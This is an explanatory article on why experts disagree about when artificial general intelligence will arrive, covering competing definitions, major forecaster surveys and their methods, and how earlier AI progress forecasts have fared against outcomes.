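# Expert disagreement over when AGI will arrive, and the policies each side draws from it

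## What the experts disagree about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Experts who study the same systems disagree about when they will succeed. Some expect AGI before 2030, others expect it after 2045, and some doubt that today's methods will lead to it at all. They also disagree about what would happen after it arrives. The dispute matters outside the field because a government that expects AGI in two years has reasons to hurry, or to call a halt, that a government expecting it in 2050 does not.

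Part of the quarrel is only about words.

### What the words mean

OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). This definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, with thresholds ranging from the abilities of a well-educated adult to an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

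People who agree about what GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, can do can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define AGI differently. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) define it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". GPT-5 plausibly meets this definition, since leading models of that year beat human experts on some graduate-level science questions and did very well at competition mathematics and coding. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a stricter definition. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of thought, including reasoning, memory and perception, on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, compared with 27 percent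 for its predecessor, GPT-4, and did badly on long-term memory.

Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, thinks the term "AGI" means less now that fairly general systems exist. It made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, he said in remarks that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 carried in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

Surveys of AI researchers use two more exact terms. The research group AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be close together, yet the median forecasts in the 2023 survey were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues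 explain the gap partly by saying that full automation also depends on economic deployment, although the survey defines it only by what machines could do. They also use "HLMI" in two senses, because an older survey applied the term to machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Comparing two HLMI dates therefore requires checking which sense each one uses.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, but the term is also used loosely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two more precise milestones, defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world without the AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at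 virtually all tasks. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) applied "superintelligence" to both in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though an AI that excels only at AI research is much narrower than one that outperforms every lawyer and chemist.

Even people who share a definition of AGI can also seem to disagree because they are forecasting different events. A capability can exist in one company's laboratory for some time before many people use it, and it can take longer still to show up in wages or output. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually forecast the laboratory date, while economists forecast the date of visible effects. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

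### Three separate questions

Even when they agree on what the terms mean, experts disagree about three questions that people tend to conflate. The first is when AGI will arrive. The second is whether scaling, which means more computing power, data and training within known methods, will be enough to reach it, or whether present methods lack something essential that only a new idea can supply. The third is how fast the world will change once AGI exists.

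An expert's view of how AGI will be built does not determine when they expect it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who led research at Meta for years, thinks current systems lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave and what causes what, and in 2022 he proposed a different design to supply one. In 2024 he still put human-level AI at "several years if not a decade" away. Someone could share his diagnosis and expect the missing idea within three years. Nobody knows how long an undiscovered idea will take to find, so it could come earlier or later than expected. One version of the view that AGI needs a breakthrough does imply a later date. Sarma and colleagues describe critics who think that present systems also lack the capacity to invent their own successors. If so, humans must make the breakthrough themselves, and handing AI research over to machines would not speed it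 up.

Experts who agree on when AGI will arrive can also disagree about what happens afterwards. Much of the argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. Those who expect slow diffusion usually regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which finds uses across most of the economy and brings its benefits over decades as people reorganise their work around it. But "fast" and "slow" can also describe progress inside the laboratory, so two forecasters who expect the same future could describe it in opposite terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of an AI "takeoff" by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and by "fast" he meant minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic growth. In his "slow" takeoff, output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in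 one, which would still be far faster than any growth in the historical record.

Some people who think AGI is far off still expect it to have large effects. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that he did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker does until 2045 or later. He rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, but he expects explosive economic growth once the automation arrives.

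The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes nearly the reverse position. In a July 2026 conference keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he treated self-improving AI as a serious possibility but denied that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim would hold even if AGI came next year. But it is about jobs, so someone worried about a dangerous system inside the laboratory could accept it and still be worried.

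In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Naam expects AI progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but he sees no sign of a sudden jump to superintelligence. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

| Combination | Expert | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, on the present trend, with fast effects | Daniel Kokotajlo (November 2026) | Lifland and colleagues |
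| New idea needed, perhaps within a decade | Yann LeCun (2022 and 2024) | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI late, then explosive growth | Ege Erdil (2025) | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Slow effects on work, whatever the laboratory date | Arvind Narayanan (July 2026) | AI as Normal Technology |
| Very rapid progress, no explosion | Ramez Naam (September 2026) | Naam |

Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, is the only person in the table who gives the near-term answer to all three questions. He and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down.

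### What counts as a breakthrough

Whether scaling is enough depends on what counts as a new idea, and the reasoning models of 2024 are hard to classify. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known. Earlier chatbots began answering almost immediately, but o1 first wrote out a long series of intermediate steps. OpenAI trained it to do this well by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and receives a reward when the result is good. This works best when nobody can dispute whether a result is good, which Hastings-Woodhouse gives as one explanation for why reasoning models improved so much in mathematics and coding.

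Whether o1 was a breakthrough is debatable. Reinforcement learning was an old technique that Google DeepMind had used years earlier in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but researchers were surprised by how well it worked on general-purpose language models. o1 fits the views of both camps in the debate as Sarma and colleagues describe it. Believers in scaling already count step-by-step reasoning among the aids they expect to use, while their opponents count new ways of training among the innovations they think the field still needs.

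By one usable test, a change is a breakthrough if the methods already in use could not have produced the new ability at any affordable cost, even with more computing power, data and training. LeCun's design would qualify if he is right about what is missing, but a cheaper chip would not. Reasoning models are a borderline case because nobody knows how capable a vastly larger model of the 2023 kind would have been.

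Experts who call o1 a breakthrough must accept that an existing company can make one from existing parts, and that more breakthroughs may follow quickly. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, came only months later and scored 20 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by subject experts, on which o1 had scored 8 percent. The need for another breakthrough is therefore a rather weak reason to expect AGI to arrive late. Experts who call o1 scaling are using the word to mean much more than building the same thing bigger, so they can no longer predict the date of AGI from the growth in computing power alone.

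### A timeline is a spread of chances

In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution. It gives one person's estimate of the chance that a stated level of AI will have arrived by each coming year. When someone gives a single year, it is often the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, published an unusually explicit forecast in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. If each date means the end of the year, he considers AGI as likely to arrive by the end of 2027 as in the next seven years, in the eleven years after that, or after 2045, if ever.

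| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Implied chance per year, if it has not come earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2027 | 25% | about 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | about 6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | about 6% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | |

The last column gives the yearly chance that AGI arrives, assuming it has not arrived already. Alexander's forecast implies a 75 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a 50 percent chance that it has not by the end of 2034, and a 25 percent chance that it has not by the end of 2045. If *p* is the yearly chance between the first two dates, then (1 − *p*)⁷ = 50/75, which makes *p* about 5.6 percent. Between the last two, (1 − *p*)¹¹ = 25/50, and *p* is about 6.1 percent. Alexander therefore sees a high chance of AGI at the start of his range, then a nearly constant yearly chance for almost two decades. This fits his reasons.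 If current trends hold, AI reaches human level near the beginning of his range. If they fail, perhaps because of a worldwide shortage of computing power that he expects around 2028, no later year is especially likely.

A reporter could accurately describe Alexander's forecast as either "a few years away" or "decades away." He gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving within eighteen months, which is very large for an event of this size, and thinks it just as likely that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2045. The most likely date can also differ from the median. Alexander's probabilities are most concentrated in the months up to the end of 2027, but he still puts the odds at three to one against AGI arriving by then. The same difference caused confusion over *AI 2027*. As Antena 3 reported, the year in the title was its authors' most likely date for fully autonomous programming, and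 some of them had later dates in mind.

One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post confused what AI can do with what it is used to do. He or she took "25 percent by 2027" to mean that knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet. Others replied that "can do" is different from "does do". Alexander had given separate odds for the delay between AI that could do 90 percent of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them: a 25 percent chance of less than three years and a 50 percent chance of less than ten. Another commenter multiplied the two 25 percent chances and got a one in sixteen chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. That is only a rough guide, because it treats the two as independent, and an AI good enough to arrive early might also speed its own adoption. Alexander's median wait from AGI to AI that is plainly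 smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields is four years, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI appears before human-level AI has finished spreading.

Forecasts also change. Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, and within it to Eli Lifland's later dates rather than Kokotajlo's earlier ones. In November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Largely because of that report, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Fisher and Severini had argued in early 2025 that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts. Lifland's change suggests that measurement matters more than they allowed. But they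 were not entirely wrong, because Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, read the same report, used the same definition of a superhuman AI researcher, and put the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under half.

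## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have fared

Lifland and Mowshowitz speak only for themselves, but several organisations have put similar questions to hundreds or thousands of people. The answers range from "AGI already exists" to the end of the century. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from how each organisation chose its respondents and worded its question. Some of the same groups also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, which anyone can now check.

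### The surveys and their dates

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has emailed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences to ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have an even chance of existing. In 2016 their combined answer was 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a combined answer of 2059, though a later calculation makes it 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported 2047, based on 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

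AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast date for HLMI had moved earlier again, to 2042. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The expected wait for HLMI had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But these researchers answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, and would probably give an earlier date now.

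The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments on world politics.

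*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

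The year 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying it back in gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On this arithmetic AGI becomes more likely than not only around 2057. (The figure is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not be the expert with the median answer to the other.)

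The panel had also grown more impressed with AI. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance that its effects by 2040 would be on the scale of agriculture's and an 11 percent chance that they would be on the scale of the rise of humans. The combined 35 percent is well above the roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's dates imply, so at least some of the experts seem to expect a change that big from systems that fall short of the institute's definition of AGI. The panel has since turned to other topics, with a ninth wave on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and a tenth on health, growth and life satisfaction (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

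Smaller or less formal surveys give earlier dates. Around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the website AI Digest accepted its invitation to forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and nine in ten by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the forecasts in late July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

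The news site Cybernews ran the most recent survey, questioning 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent of them think AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expect it within two years, and 19.4 percent expect it in three to five years.

Two other surveys of expert opinion did not produce a date for AGI. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that 76 percent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. In a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question, according to Portfolio.

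Company leaders have given the earliest dates. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that keeps a public record of predictions, lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It also lists forecasts by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. LEAP's experts have been far more cautious. The panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts predicted far less than the leaders of AI laboratories were warning of.

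| Source | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 352 published researchers, 2016 | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 738 published researchers, 2022 | Same | 2059 or 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 published researchers, October 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | 1,580 published researchers, December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
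| Epoch AI, on the AI Digest survey | 421 self-selected forecasters, turn of 2025 | Year of HLMI | Half say 2030 or earlier |
| AAAI | 475 respondents, reported March 2025 | Will scaling current methods yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree that AGI exists, and when? | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 |
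| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | Date of the "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | 103 researchers, October 2026 | When will AGI arrive? | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
| Portfolio, on a survey of attitudes | Over 4,000 researchers, 2026 | Main worry about AI, in their own words | 3% name existential risk; no date |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 |

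### Why the dates differ

One comparison in the table comes close to isolating the effect of who is asked. The AI Digest used AI Impacts' definition of HLMI and collected its answers within a few months of AI Impacts' fourth round, yet its forecasters' median was 2030, twelve years earlier than the published researchers' median of 2042. The AI Digest found its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, so it attracted people who already followed AI forecasting. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, and three-quarters of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

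"Expert" also means different things in the two large surveys. AI Impacts invites only people with papers at six technical venues, while LEAP recruits much more widely. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's second wave, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). LEAP's experts also disagree a good deal with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and about half from the uncertainty each person expressed.

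Differing definitions also affect the forecasts, but they can't explain why LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts'. HLMI must do every task, apparently including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a human. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system must outperform very good professionals, be on sale, and be acknowledged by most of the panel. It is still less demanding overall, so one would expect LEAP's AGI to come first. Yet LEAP's experts put it eight years after HLMI, despite having seen sixteen more months of progress than AI Impacts' respondents. The Cybernews definition is the loosest of the three. It requires a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is why a fifth of those researchers can say that AGI is already here.

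Both large surveys also attach conditions that make their dates earlier. LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity" continues "without major negative disruption", so its dates leave out the chance that a war or collapse stops research. Someone who expects HLMI in 2040 if research continues undisrupted, but fears a war over Taiwan, would still report 2040.

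Wording has the largest effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI ("every task") and others about the full automation of labour ("every occupation"), as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. In the December 2024 answers, the date for full automation was 2098, 56 years after the HLMI date of 2042. The gap in the previous round was 69 years. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the differences in definition and phrasing contribute. Because the two dates come from different people, no respondent contradicted themselves or had to reconcile the dates. A researcher asked both questions might well have hesitated to give answers so far apart.

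AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, found that the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, had been reported far more widely than the date for full automation. It merged the two into a single estimate for that reason. AI Impacts had already admitted in 2022 that its headline date "biasedly" omitted the automation answers. Both dates have moved earlier, with full automation going from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

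Some of the researchers Cybernews surveyed expect AGI soon but think it needs a fundamental breakthrough first. Of the 103 respondents, 54 (52.4 percent) said that AGI needs such a breakthrough and 68 (66 percent) said that AGI exists or will within five years, so at least 19 gave both answers. For superintelligence, the share who think a breakthrough is needed rises to 69.6 percent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. AAAI's 76 percent in 2025 and Cybernews's 52 percent in 2026 don't show that researchers have become more confident in scaling, because the samples and questions are too different and the Cybernews sample is small.

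### The case against the two main surveys

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not take part. If people with strong opinions about AGI are more likely to respond, the results will lean towards their opinions, and nobody can tell from the replies alone whether that makes the forecast date earlier or later. AI Impacts also thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds names. The survey therefore probably misses many of the people who know the newest systems best. But their money and careers also depend on fast progress, which could bias their forecasts, so it is less clear that their absence makes the survey worse.

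Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, made a more basic complaint, calling the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions". The 2024 round contains a contradiction besides the 56-year gap. Its median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is twelve years after the survey's date for machines that do *every* task better than people. It seems more likely that many respondents answered each question on its own, without a worked-out picture of the future, than that they thought such problems would take even a machine better than any mathematician another decade.

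AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies to critics of the survey's best-known result, the chance that researchers give to human extinction or something similar. It points out that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about this in two different ways, and that the four versions of the question produced similar answers. In 2023 the median was 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other. This is a good defence of the risk figures, but the dates depend much more on wording. When AI Impacts varied the wording of the timing question, the answer moved by more than half a century. Its surveys are therefore better evidence of the direction of opinion, which has shifted towards earlier dates in every round, than of any particular year.

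LEAP's critics have focused on a question from its early waves about how far AI will have come by the end of 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slow version describes AGI or something close to it, so panelists who expected much less had no suitable option.

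A blogger called titotal found a different fault in the same question. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario, but it published the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 percent, as if it were the probability of that scenario coming true. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that a quarter of the panel will judge it closer to rapid. She should answer 25 percent for the rapid scenario even though she gives it no chance of coming true as written. The blogger also argued, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was long and complicated.

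The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. It kept the question's format because it wants forecasts that someone can eventually score, and it said the error did not affect its main findings. The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because it has no list of scenarios and asks for the probability of a single event, a majority vote. But because the event is still a vote, a panelist who thinks that AGI will exist in 2040 and that economists will take another five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045.

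In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would beat human superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's summaries, saying that the full report gives a very different impression from the blog post about it. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in when AI is expected to beat superforecasters.

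### Forecasts that have come due

It is too early to score forecasts of AGI for 2042 or 2050, so people can only score shorter-term forecasts by the same kinds of experts.

The oldest set of forecasts did well. In 2016, AI Impacts asked experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay, folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events and concluded that the experts as a whole had got the pace "just right".

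Later forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute later graded the first 38 questions to be settled. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI scored much higher than both groups expected on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The superforecasters had the better record on world politics, but their habit of assuming that things will change slowly may have hurt them here.

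In a survey about 2025, AI Digest's readers predicted scores on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the median forecast was close for most of them. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2 percent when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24 percent around the time people were answering. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The readers overestimated scores on a test of software repairs and underestimated them on a test of computer security. They were furthest off on the combined earnings of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The true figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that problems with the question, such as an out-of-date starting figure, accounted for only part of the error.

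LEAP's members did worse at the same kind of task. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI passed that score before the end of 2025 and had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also too low. Its experts forecast 14 percent for 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. For the end of 2025, the institute gives a score of 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd gives 53 percent as the best result. Both scores are more than double what the experts forecast for a year later.

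In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80 percent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

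The experts expected AI to reach eight hours on this measure in 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, but going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. So the median expert roughly continued the trend through the end of 2026 and then assumed it would slow to about a quarter of its pace. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Neither group has been proved wrong about the later years, but there was no sign of a slowdown by May 2026, and much of the panel's caution about AGI may rest on the same assumption that progress will slow.

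The table collects these forecasts with some others that Todd graded in October 2026.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest readers: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest readers: Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest readers: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
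| LEAP experts: time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI Impacts respondents: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, unverified |

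The last row would show the largest error if a proof announced by OpenAI holds up. In September 2026 the company said that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd thinks that this could take several years. If they accept it, the median forecast by AI researchers in December 2024 will have been 28 years too late, for an event less than two years away. LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind, but the cognitive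 scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

If the proof fails, the researchers' median date could still be right. Todd's broader point would still have support, because he also cites OpenAI's October 2026 claim to have solved hundreds of other open problems. But like the proof, that claim comes from the company selling the system, and Todd states it with more confidence than an outsider can justify so soon.

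### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others, has so far been among the more accurate forecasts, though many readers found it extreme. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described, according to an assessment that Todd quotes, and its revenue forecast was too low. At that speed, a development that the scenario places 24 months after publication would arrive three to ten months late.

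There are two reasons for caution about this assessment. First, the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario and is therefore grading its own forecast. Second, only the scenario's less dramatic predictions can be checked so far, namely that AI gets steadily better at coding and companies earn more from it. Its dramatic claims are about what happens once AI does most AI research, and the dates for those have not yet arrived. Being nearly right about a trend for eighteen months does not show that the forecast is right about whether the trend will later accelerate sharply.

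Company leaders' forecasts look very poor by one assessment and quite good by another. AI Forecast Ledger had followed eleven prominent predictions by September 2026. Five had reached their deadlines, and four of those had failed: the three by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The only success was the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Todd concludes that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. He says that someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

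These verdicts are compatible. The Ledger gives a forecast that came true eight months late the same mark as one that was wrong by decades, and it says it collects the loudest predictions, so its five cases are a poor sample. Todd's rule is more useful for planning, but it is a loose summary and only works for promises a few months ahead. A leader who is reliably a year late about next year's product could be wrong by twenty years about AGI. Musk's forecast, which comes closest in the Ledger to a date for AGI, failed.

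### Todd's scorecard

Todd tested the common complaint that AI is overhyped and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Of his own formal forecasts, three were inside the range he had given and two were much too slow. He has an interest in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and evidence that progress is faster than people think makes that article look better. He also chose which forecasts to include, and many of them are about benchmarks. However, he reports his failures plainly, and the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same conclusion about the superforecasters when it graded its own 2022 tournament.

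Todd's explanation of his errors probably applies to other forecasters too. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2 percent to 4 percent has doubled its score, and the equivalent gain from 10 percent would take it to 20 percent, not 12. Forecasters who think in percentage points will therefore expect almost no progress for years and then find that models have nearly mastered the test. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

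The same scorecard partly supports the view that AI will change the economy slowly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They did underestimate how much AI would be used at work. AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most of the panel had expected 4 percent, but this error was much smaller than the one on FrontierMath.

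### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, respondents gave both an HLMI date and a set of benchmark forecasts. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the respondents who expected it later, who were very slightly more accurate. A year of results on five benchmarks therefore doesn't show that forecasters who underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026 are also underestimating how soon AGI will come.

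The camps often agree about benchmark scores but disagree about how much work remains after a model has passed the test. Erdil, whose forecast is 2045 or later, can accept the same forecast of next year's scores as Lifland. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. By the end of 2025, the best model had slightly exceeded the human baseline on it. But RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so a model can do very well on the benchmark and still be unable to take over the research.

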